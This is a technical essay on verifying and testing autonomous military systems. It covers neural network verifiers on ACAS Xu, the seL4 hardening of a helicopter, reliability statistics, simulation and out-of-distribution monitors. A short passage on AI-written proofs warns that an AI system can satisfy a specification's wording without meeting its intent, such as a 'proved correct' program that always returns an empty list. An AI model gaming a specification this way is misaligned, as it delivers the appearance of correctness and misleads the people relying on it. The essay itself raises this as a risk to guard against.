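Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as inequalities, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. If

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

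then "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, with plenty of vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". If

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200,

then either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" must have the lowest score.

### How Reluplex searches the cases

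Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum b of its inputs and outputs f = max(0, b), so it passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fixing each unit as on (f = b) or off (f = 0) reduces the network to linear equations. A standard algorithm, the simplex method, can then determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network.

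Their method, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the conditions but breaks the property, and delays choosing whether each unit is on or off. The simplex method temporarily allows values outside their permitted ranges and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex does the same with units whose f and b disagree. It splits the problem into one branch with the unit on and another with it off only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range that each value can take. Once a range shows that b must be positive or negative, the unit is settled without a split. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

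A tiny network from their paper shows the steps. It has one input, x, and two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The algorithm must determine whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0. The network's output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and, to keep the sum correct, raises the first unit's output f to 0.5 as well. That unit's input b is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises b to 0.5, and therefore x too. The second unit now has b = −0.5 and f = 0, which the rule allows. The algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.5, without having to split.

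On the real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to resolve the rest. They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple test problems, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one, while the best of the other solvers solved three.

| Property, in words | Networks | Result | Hours |
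|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close, ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
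| 5. Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

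Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The settled cases took about ten days of computing.

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault. The network contradicted the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the remedy was to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 networks because it was too strict, and the networks' behaviour was acceptable. They tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn advisory, "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

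Property 3 held on every network tested, but it is a weaker guarantee than it seems. The two aircraft's speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so at 1,800 feet apart they are less than a second from meeting. Even an immediate strong turn would move the slowest aircraft covered by the property only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof is useful because it rules out a "clear of conflict" report at the last moment, but aircraft at the same height may still collide.

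### Verifiers since 2017

Most of the leading tools now push a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculate limits that the output cannot exceed. These limits are quick to compute but loose. In the tiny network above, if x can be anything from −1 to 1, each hidden unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so a simple calculation limits the sum to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never on together. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, the tool splits the range at x = 0. In each half one unit is off, so the limit drops to 1, which is enough for the proof. Developers call this branch and bound, and graphics processors can handle thousands of branches at once. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) instead extends the original method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

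Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered in 2025 and that α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool from a group led by the University of Illinois, won. It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

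ACAS Xu is now one of the easier tests. The 2026 organisers ran the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 cases, with 116 seconds allowed for each. Three tools settled all of them, including the five that Reluplex could not settle, proving 139 and refuting 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for dozens of cases, although it ran on newer hardware than Reluplex.

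The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters (learned numbers), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it, each of which was that the network's answer stays the same under specified changes to between one pixel and every pixel in the image. Size is therefore less of a barrier than it was, but difficulty also depends on other factors. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 problems from much smaller networks, which the organisers had chosen partly because they were hard.

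The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong or unsupported answers in the main track. The winner gave one, and a tool with a last-minute bug gave 955. A false "proved" is hard to catch, because the competition normally marks it wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about one type of image network, while the winner managed 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the people who set those problems had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the score does little to confirm them. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

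### A helicopter under attack

Network verifiers check one component, whereas DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied proof to the software of a whole aircraft, though only to protect it from intruders. In 2013 professional attackers working for its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attackers could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

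Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and sends commands to a separate flight computer. They moved the old software onto seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, and split it into isolated compartments. They rewrote the critical parts and left the camera software, which they expected to have weaknesses, in its own compartment. In February 2017 the attackers tried again in flight, with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA. The attackers had all the code and documentation, full control of the camera compartment from the start, and a virus on a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter.

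Several proofs supported that confidence:

- The kernel's code does only what its specification allows.
- No component can gain more access than its designers gave it, change another component's data without permission, or read that data without permission.
- The configuration that the software tools generate matches the engineers' diagram of which components may communicate.

Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, adds in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the researchers proved system-wide properties such as memory safety, which rules out a common class of programming errors that attackers exploit.

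Other parts of the argument were not proved. The engineers assumed that the encryption was correct and strong, and they excluded radio jamming, although it is one of the most likely attacks on a military aircraft. The kernel proofs did not cover timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. The start-up proof covered a model of the start-up program, not its actual code. The engineers argued only informally from these theorems to the conclusion that the helicopter was secure.

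Isolating the camera software doesn't ensure that the data it sends are true. According to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the camera can lock on to a spot on the ground, calculate its coordinates and so guide the helicopter into an orbit around it. Someone who controls the camera software can't reach the flight controls but can send false coordinates. The mission software checks the data it receives, but no one has proved that data which pass the check are true.

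HACMS still protected an existing aircraft against skilled attackers with full knowledge of its design, which network verification has not done. One failed attack is weak evidence that others would fail, but the proofs also cover attacks the team did not try. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since completed an initial integration of seL4 with its own mission software for autonomous aircraft.

### Proofs about an agent's choices

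In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster examine how to verify an autonomous system's decisions. They assign high-level choices to a "rational agent", a program written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, and leave low-level control to separate software. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "the vessel ahead is a trawler". Because the agent's reasons are explicit in its code, a model checker can examine what the agent chooses under every combination of beliefs that the sensors might supply.

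For the patrol boat, a property of this kind would be

G ¬(the agent chooses action a, and believes that a is unsafe)

where G and ¬ again mean "always" and "not". A proof would show that the boat never knowingly picks a dangerous action. It would not show that the action is safe. If the cameras mistake a warship for a trawler, the agent forms a false belief, makes a choice that would be sensible if the belief were true, and sails into danger without breaking the property.

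The proof covers only the program's choices given its beliefs. We judge human officers in a similar way, by whether they acted reasonably on what they knew, and no proof could guarantee good outcomes in a world that nobody can model completely. After an accident, the proof lets investigators look for the fault in the program's beliefs instead of its choice. The method needs a program with explicit beliefs, so engineers can't apply it directly to a planner trained by machine learning.

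### A warship has no formula

The ACAS Xu properties can be written as inequalities because distance, angle and speed are numbers with a clear meaning. A camera image is also a list of numbers, but no inequality separates images that show a warship from those that don't, so a verifier has no such property to check.

Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take one image with a known label and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This helps against an enemy who makes tiny, calculated changes to the input. But the proof covers only that image and others very close to it. If the image shows a ship, the proof doesn't cover the same ship from another angle. It also doesn't show that the answer is right, because a network can give the same wrong answer for all the images covered.

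Making a network robust can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks that developers trained to be provably robust on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One built to withstand small changes classified 84 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and a verifier could prove for 66 per cent of images that the network would still be correct after any such change. For a network built to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any case.

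Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that draws images. One set of problems in the competition concerns a program that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The second network draws a picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scenery, and the program steers in response to that picture. Verifiers can then prove statements about positions and steering instead of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. But the results cover only the pictures that the second network can draw. Testing has to establish whether these resemble what a real camera captures in rain or low sun.

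### From one network to the whole system

A proof about a network covers one answer at a time, but whether an aircraft avoids a collision depends on a long series of answers, how the aircraft moves after each one, and sensor errors. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether following the networks' advice prevents collisions to future work.

Closed-loop reachability analysis checks whether a boat steered by a neural network could enter a forbidden area. It starts with the set of all positions and speeds the boat might have and calculates every rudder command the network could give for them. Equations of motion then give the set of places the boat could be a second later, and the analysis repeats the two steps. If none of the sets touches the forbidden area, the boat is safe from every starting point throughout the period calculated. However, each step rounds the set up to a shape the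 computer can handle, so the errors accumulate. A 48-hour patrol at one step per second would need 172,800 steps, and the calculated set might cover half the sea long before the end.

Engineers can sometimes avoid long calculations by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures how far the system is from where it should be. To prove that the controller always reduces this quantity, they need to check only a single step. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 problems of this kind for a simplified drone, proving 68 and refuting 12. The drone model was a small neural network that approximated the equations of flight, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

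Engineers can also divide a proof among components by using contracts, in which each component guarantees something provided that the others keep their own guarantees. Suppose the patrol boat has to stay at least 500 metres away from unidentified vessels, and the perception component guarantees that its distances are accurate to within 10 per cent. A vessel at 500 metres could appear to be at 550, so the planner has to keep the reported distance at 550 metres or more. Engineers can prove that the planner does this, but they have to test the 10 per cent figure at sea. While the boat is under way, a monitor can watch for signs that a component has broken its guarantee.

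Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe a tool for joining proofs about networks to proofs about the programs around them. Take a simple car that has to stay on a road. A proof assistant can show that it does so for any sequence of valid sensor readings, as long as its controller satisfies one condition. If the current position reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 of the centre line, then

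| controller(x, y) + 2x − y | < 1.25

A network verifier can check this inequality for a neural network, and the proof assistant then uses the result as a step in its proof. The hard part is finding a condition that is strong enough to keep the car on the road and that a real network can satisfy.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. If "clear of conflict" scores 0.70000001 and "weak left" scores 0.7, a rounding error can reverse their order and change the advice. Rounding also affects the software that checks the proofs. One such verifier, Reluplex, measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this "does not guarantee soundness", so their proofs are very strong evidence but not certain.

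Rounding error remains a problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. That settled the scoring, but the same network can still give slightly different results on another processor. A navy that wants a proof to apply to its boat should either prove the property with a margin larger than any rounding error or analyse the exact arithmetic of the onboard computer.

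### Has AI made proof cheaper?

Proving that code is correct has traditionally taken specialists a great deal of work, and AI now does some of it. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems succeeded at 27 per cent of attempts to produce verified code in Lean, 44 per cent in Rust and 82 per cent in Dafny, three programming languages for which proof tools exist. The speaker expected quick improvement. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an add-on that lets AI coding agents run more than 60 existing verifiers without an expert to set them up.

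Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is the clearest sign of falling costs. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors, and finished ahead of tools that other groups had developed for years. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct, and the evidence for it comes from tests. It is reasonable to believe that the cost of a proof of flight software has fallen, but success rates and a single project don't show by how much.

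As proofs become easier to produce, a poor specification becomes more dangerous, because an AI system can satisfy its wording without doing what people wanted. A program asked for a list of nearby vessels without duplicates could return an empty list every time and still be proved correct. The newsletter *New open tool* says that AI can already prove its code correct, and that the remaining problem is the "intent gap" between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted. It describes the developers' own tool, claimcheck, which has a language model translate each formal statement back into English without seeing the original requirement, and then compares the translation with that requirement.

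That should catch many translation errors. It would not have caught the mistake in ACAS Xu's property 2, where the formula matched the English. The researchers had specified a requirement they didn't need, and they discovered this only after the proof failed on 35 networks and someone investigated why.

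## Statistical testing and how much of it a reliability claim needs

A trial runs the actual patrol boat in water, with corrosion, spray and wiring faults that no mathematical model includes. But testers have to infer from the missions they ran how the boat would perform on others, and they use statistics to calculate how many trials that inference needs.

### Deriving the number of trials

Suppose each mission fails with probability p, regardless of how the others went. The boat completes n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.01, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A boat that bad or worse would pass the test less than one time in 20, so statisticians say that passing it supports a failure probability below 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent describes how often the test would catch a bad boat, not the probability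 that this boat is good.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to the accepted risk of passing a bad boat, α, and solving for n gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. With α = 0.05, a claim of 1 in 100 needs 299 trials without failure, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995. A handy approximation is 3/p. At 48 hours per patrol, one boat would need about 20 months for the first test and more than 16 years for the second.

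A single failure makes the test much longer. The tester then has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = α

For p = 0.01, allowing one failure requires 473 trials, and allowing two requires 628. Testers have to choose how many failures to allow beforehand. If they start with 299 trials and extend the test whenever the boat fails, a bad boat gets several chances to pass, and the overall risk of passing it rises above 5 per cent.

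The failure-free test also rejects many good boats. A boat that fails in 1 mission in 200, half the claimed failure rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without failure. To have an 80 per cent chance, a boat would have to fail no more than about once in 1,340 missions. The developer must therefore build a much better boat than the navy asked for, or the navy must pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

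For a failure rate of λ per hour, the same reasoning gives a test of about 3/λ hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

### Rates too low to test

A common requirement for civil airliners is that the probability of a catastrophic failure be no more than one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the requirement unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems.

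In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a requirement ten times stricter, with one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

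Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem with redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two vision networks trained on the same photographs of ships would probably fail on some of the same inputs too.

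A test of feasible length also cannot establish that software versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably produce no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different argument. For an observer who had no prior opinion about a program and has seen it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion hours without failure first.

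Both papers conclude that testing alone cannot establish such rates, and faster computers have not reduced the testing time for machines that have to run in the real world. Testing can support more modest claims, such as that a navy's boat completes 99 per cent of its patrols. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, safety software is never assumed to do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 tests without a failure would support. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where a failure would be catastrophic, it makes sense to rely on something simpler than the software under test.

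### Driverless cars as a comparison

Cars provide the best data on such testing, because people count both the crashes and the miles. American traffic kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

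Young (2020) disputes estimates of this size in *Automated Driving System Safety*. He finds that millions of miles are enough in California, the United States as a whole and China, but that Sweden needs 1.9 billion miles because its drivers have so few fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's formula gives much larger totals than Young's at the American death rate, so the two analyses must be making different comparisons. In both, a safer human benchmark means a longer test.

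Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about the same as RAND's lower figure. That does not complete RAND's test, which assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate, and Waymo's software changed over those years. The company could draw conclusions sooner by counting events more common than deaths. Its cars had 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets, or 55 fewer crashes than expected at the human rate. This comparison leaves out freeways.

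A short clean record is much weaker evidence. Waymo reports no crashes of this kind in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. At the human rate there, 0.22 per million miles, the expected number is 1.9. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a 15 per cent chance, exp(−1.9), of a clean record.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The researchers first had to decide which crashes to count, and judged that people would probably have told the police about only 22 per cent of 736 public-road crashes that Waymo and other companies had reported with the automation engaged.

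Waymo could gather these miles by carrying passengers in the cities where it wanted to show its cars were safe. A navy can gather hours on peacetime patrols, but the conditions it most wants to know about may not arise until a war starts.

### Trials have to resemble use

The formula for n assumes that every trial is a random draw from the missions the boat will face. Suppose the boat fails with probability 0.001 in familiar conditions and 0.05 in unfamiliar ones. If 5 per cent of missions are unfamiliar, the average failure probability is

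0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

If an opponent raises the unfamiliar share to 50 per cent, by jamming signals or disguising ships, it becomes

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0255

This is about seven times worse, although the boat has not changed. If the navy had run all 299 trials in familiar conditions, the boat would have had a 74 per cent chance of passing. A pass would have earned it a certificate supporting a failure probability below 1 per cent, even though it now fails in 2.55 per cent of missions.

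Random sampling from peacetime missions only partly solves the problem. About 15 of the 299 trials would be in unfamiliar conditions, and 15 successes show only that the failure probability in those conditions is below 18 per cent. It is better to test each kind of condition separately and report separate results, so that commanders can recalculate the average when the mix of conditions changes. This requires another 299 trials without failure for every condition in which the navy wants to claim a failure probability below 1 in 100. An opponent may still find a condition that the tests did not cover.

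The insurance institute's study shows how much results can vary with the surroundings. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, but the sample was small. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

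Trials also have to be independent. If the navy runs 299 short trials in one calm week, it has 299 observations of the engine but effectively only one of the weather. Bad visibility could cause most of the boat's failures, and the trials would miss all of those if the week was clear.

### What an update does to the count

If an update leaves most of the code unchanged, trials of the old software still provide some evidence about the new version's reliability. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that the update made the software less reliable.

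Suppose the old software had a failure probability of 0.001, and engineers think there is a 2 per cent chance that the update introduced a fault that spoils one mission in 20. The expected failure probability is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198

so a small doubt about the update has almost doubled it. A run of 59 clean trials would largely rule out a fault of that size, because a boat with it would get through them only about 5 per cent of the time. The same run would do little to rule out a fault that spoils one mission in 500, which would escape notice 89 per cent of the time. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, the possible increase in unreliability from a bad fix is "unbounded", and the only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure that comes from it.

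After a system is modified, how many of the earlier test results still count depends on what changed. If engineers correct radio software that runs in an isolated compartment, they have good grounds for keeping the evidence about steering. Retraining a vision network can alter millions of learned numbers at once, and no inspection will show which ship types the change affected. Engineers can replay stored images to check that the new network still classifies them correctly, but this check covers only those images. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests.

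### Reliability growth curves

Growth curves are an attempt to use the evidence from earlier versions of the software. Testers run the software until it fails, fix the fault, run it again and record the time between failures. If the intervals lengthen in a regular way, testers can fit a curve to estimate the current version's reliability.

In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

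Butler and Finelli extended one such curve to see how long it would take to reach airliner standards. Their program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs they examined, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

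The curves work well at modest levels of reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini think that testers can often tell which predictions to trust. The curves rely on the assumptions that fixes help on average and that later use resembles the tests. The first assumption is less safe for a learned component, because retraining it to fix one error can cause others. A curve fitted to peacetime trials also would not predict how reliable the system is when an enemy first uses a new jammer.

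### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers usually have some confidence in a system before they test it, perhaps from proofs about part of the software or years of experience with an earlier boat. Bayesian statistics can combine that confidence with the test results, but it normally requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend all of those numbers.

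In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses worst-case assumptions for the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the simple case of one expert's claim about the probability of failure.

Suppose the patrol boat's engineers are 90 per cent confident that it fails in at most 1 mission in 1,000, and the navy wants to be 95 per cent confident of at most 1 in 100. The most pessimistic reading puts the 90 per cent at exactly 0.001 and the other 10 per cent just above 0.01. After n clean missions, the two possibilities have weights of

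0.9 × 0.999ⁿ and 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ

The first makes up 95 per cent of the total once n reaches 83, so the navy needs 83 missions instead of 299. Here the 95 per cent really is the probability that the boat is good enough, given the engineers' opinion. If the engineers had been only 50 per cent confident at the start, the navy would need 326 missions.

The saving therefore depends on whether the 90 per cent was justified, and a developer has a motive to overstate it. The method also does not make extreme claims testable. If engineers were 90 per cent confident of one failure in 10 billion hours, they would still need 830 million failure-free hours to become 95 per cent confident of one in a billion. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis on this kind of reasoning, acknowledges that some of its results are excessively conservative, but suggests that regulators can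 use them as a warning when a developer's argument is less rigorous.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can also choose trials deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Suppose ten factors matter, such as visibility, sea state, traffic and time of day, and each has four levels. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. But if two particular levels are enough to cause a failure when they coincide, such as fog and heavy traffic, testers can expose it by including every pair of levels from different factors in at least one trial. There are 720 such pairs and each trial includes 45 of them, so testers need at least 16 trials. In practice, about 30 are enough.

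This is combinatorial coverage, not the share of cases a classifier decides for itself. It assumes that testers have listed the right factors, that four levels describe each one well enough, and that failures don't require particular levels of three or more factors to coincide. Covering triples is possible but takes many more trials. These assumptions are plausible for settings and operating modes but weaker for a vision network, which may fail because of the exact angle of the light on a wet hull.

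Covering all the pairs doesn't give a failure probability either. The trials include rare combinations as often as common ones, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the rate in service. The method is good for finding faults, but even a random sample of 30 trials with no failures would support only a claim that the failure probability is below about 10 per cent.

### Searching for failures in simulation

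Simulation removes the shortage of test hours. If a simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers, it completes 3 billion simulated hours in 300 real hours. The Department of Defense expects autonomous software to be examined in trillions of simulated scenarios.

Testers can vary the simulated conditions at random, or have a program search for failures. For the patrol boat, the program might score each run by how close the boat came to another vessel. It keeps the closest runs, slightly changes the current, the visibility or the other vessel's course, and runs them again. After a few thousand runs it may reach a collision that random sampling would produce once in a million runs. The search works best when near misses lead gradually to collisions. If a single odd image causes the failure, the scores from earlier runs don't help the program find it.

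A search of this kind shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. To estimate that, testers have to correct for having made rare conditions common. Suppose the boat collides only in an unusual cross-current that occurs on 1 mission in 10,000, and the simulator includes it in half of 1,000 runs. If 50 runs end in collision, each collision counts for

(1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000

of an ordinary one. The estimated collision probability is 50/1,000 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would have needed about 100,000 runs to produce even one collision.

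The estimate depends directly on how common the current is. If it occurs on 1 mission in 1,000, the true risk is ten times the estimate. Oceanographers can measure currents, but there is no way to measure how often a future enemy will steer a vessel across the boat's bow. Against an opponent, the search is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses to repair than for estimating probabilities.

### Checking the simulator

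These simulated hours are evidence about the boat only if the simulator predicts what the boat does. To check this, testers can choose conditions in advance, record the simulator's predictions, run the same conditions at sea and compare the results. They cannot compare rare failures directly. If the simulator predicts one collision in a million missions, 300 sea trials without a collision would be consistent with that prediction, but a boat that collides once in 1,000 missions would also have a 74 per cent chance of completing them without one.

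Testers should therefore compare simulated and real trials on quantities that every trial produces, such as the distance at which the boat first detects a vessel, its turning circle and its position errors. If the simulated boat detects trawlers in fog at 2 kilometres and the real one at 1.4, the collision estimates for fog are wrong, even though no collision has occurred. Close agreement is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in the conditions compared. Relying on it in other conditions assumes that it includes everything that matters there, even details such as how salt on a lens blurs an image.

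Littlewood and Strigini describe how to account for doubt about an assumption by estimating the probability that it holds and counting the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. If engineers are 99 per cent confident that the simulator is accurate enough, they can never claim a failure probability below about 1 per cent, however many simulated runs they add. Roughly the same claim could be supported by 299 trials at sea without a failure. Comparing the simulator with more trials at sea can raise the engineers' confidence, but the navy can hardly make such comparisons for an enemy jammer that it knows only from intelligence reports.

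## Experiments on systems that detect the limits of their knowledge

Testers cannot try the patrol boat in conditions nobody has thought of, so the navy would like the boat to detect when it is in a situation it cannot handle. Researchers have built software to do this and tested it on taxiing aircraft, runway images, simulated driving and radar images of military vehicles. It detects some kinds of unfamiliar input well and others badly.

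### Confidence scores and disagreement

A classifier computes a raw score for each type of vessel and converts the scores into percentages, usually by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Raw scores of 4 for a fishing boat, 2 for a merchant ship and 1 for a warship become 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the classifier might be right in only 63 per cent of the cases where it gives its answer a probability of 84 per cent.

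Engineers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number, T, before converting the scores to percentages. With T = 2, the same scores become 63, 23 and 14 per cent. Engineers choose T using labelled images that they kept out of training. "Fishing boat" still ranks first, so the system gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes, but its percentages better match how often it is right. A value of T that works for one coast may be wrong for another.

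Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. If all five networks report a fishing boat, that answer is more likely to be right than if two of them report a merchant ship. A variant that needs less computing switches off random parts of a single network and runs it several times. Both methods take more computing time than running one network once, and the answers can agree but still be wrong, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes.

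### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some software examines the classifier's input instead of its answer, and flags anything that differs too much from the training data. It may measure simple properties of an image, such as brightness. It may use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, usually badly if the image is unfamiliar. Or it may compare the values an image produces inside the classifier with those the training images produced.

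A network can make errors on familiar inputs and handle unfamiliar ones correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate monitor for each of three problems and tests them on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor used position and attitude data to check that the aircraft was on a permitted approach path. Another flagged images with extreme brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety or number of edges. The third compared values near the network's output with the ranges recorded for correct detections.

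They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An answer counted as correct only if the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of images.

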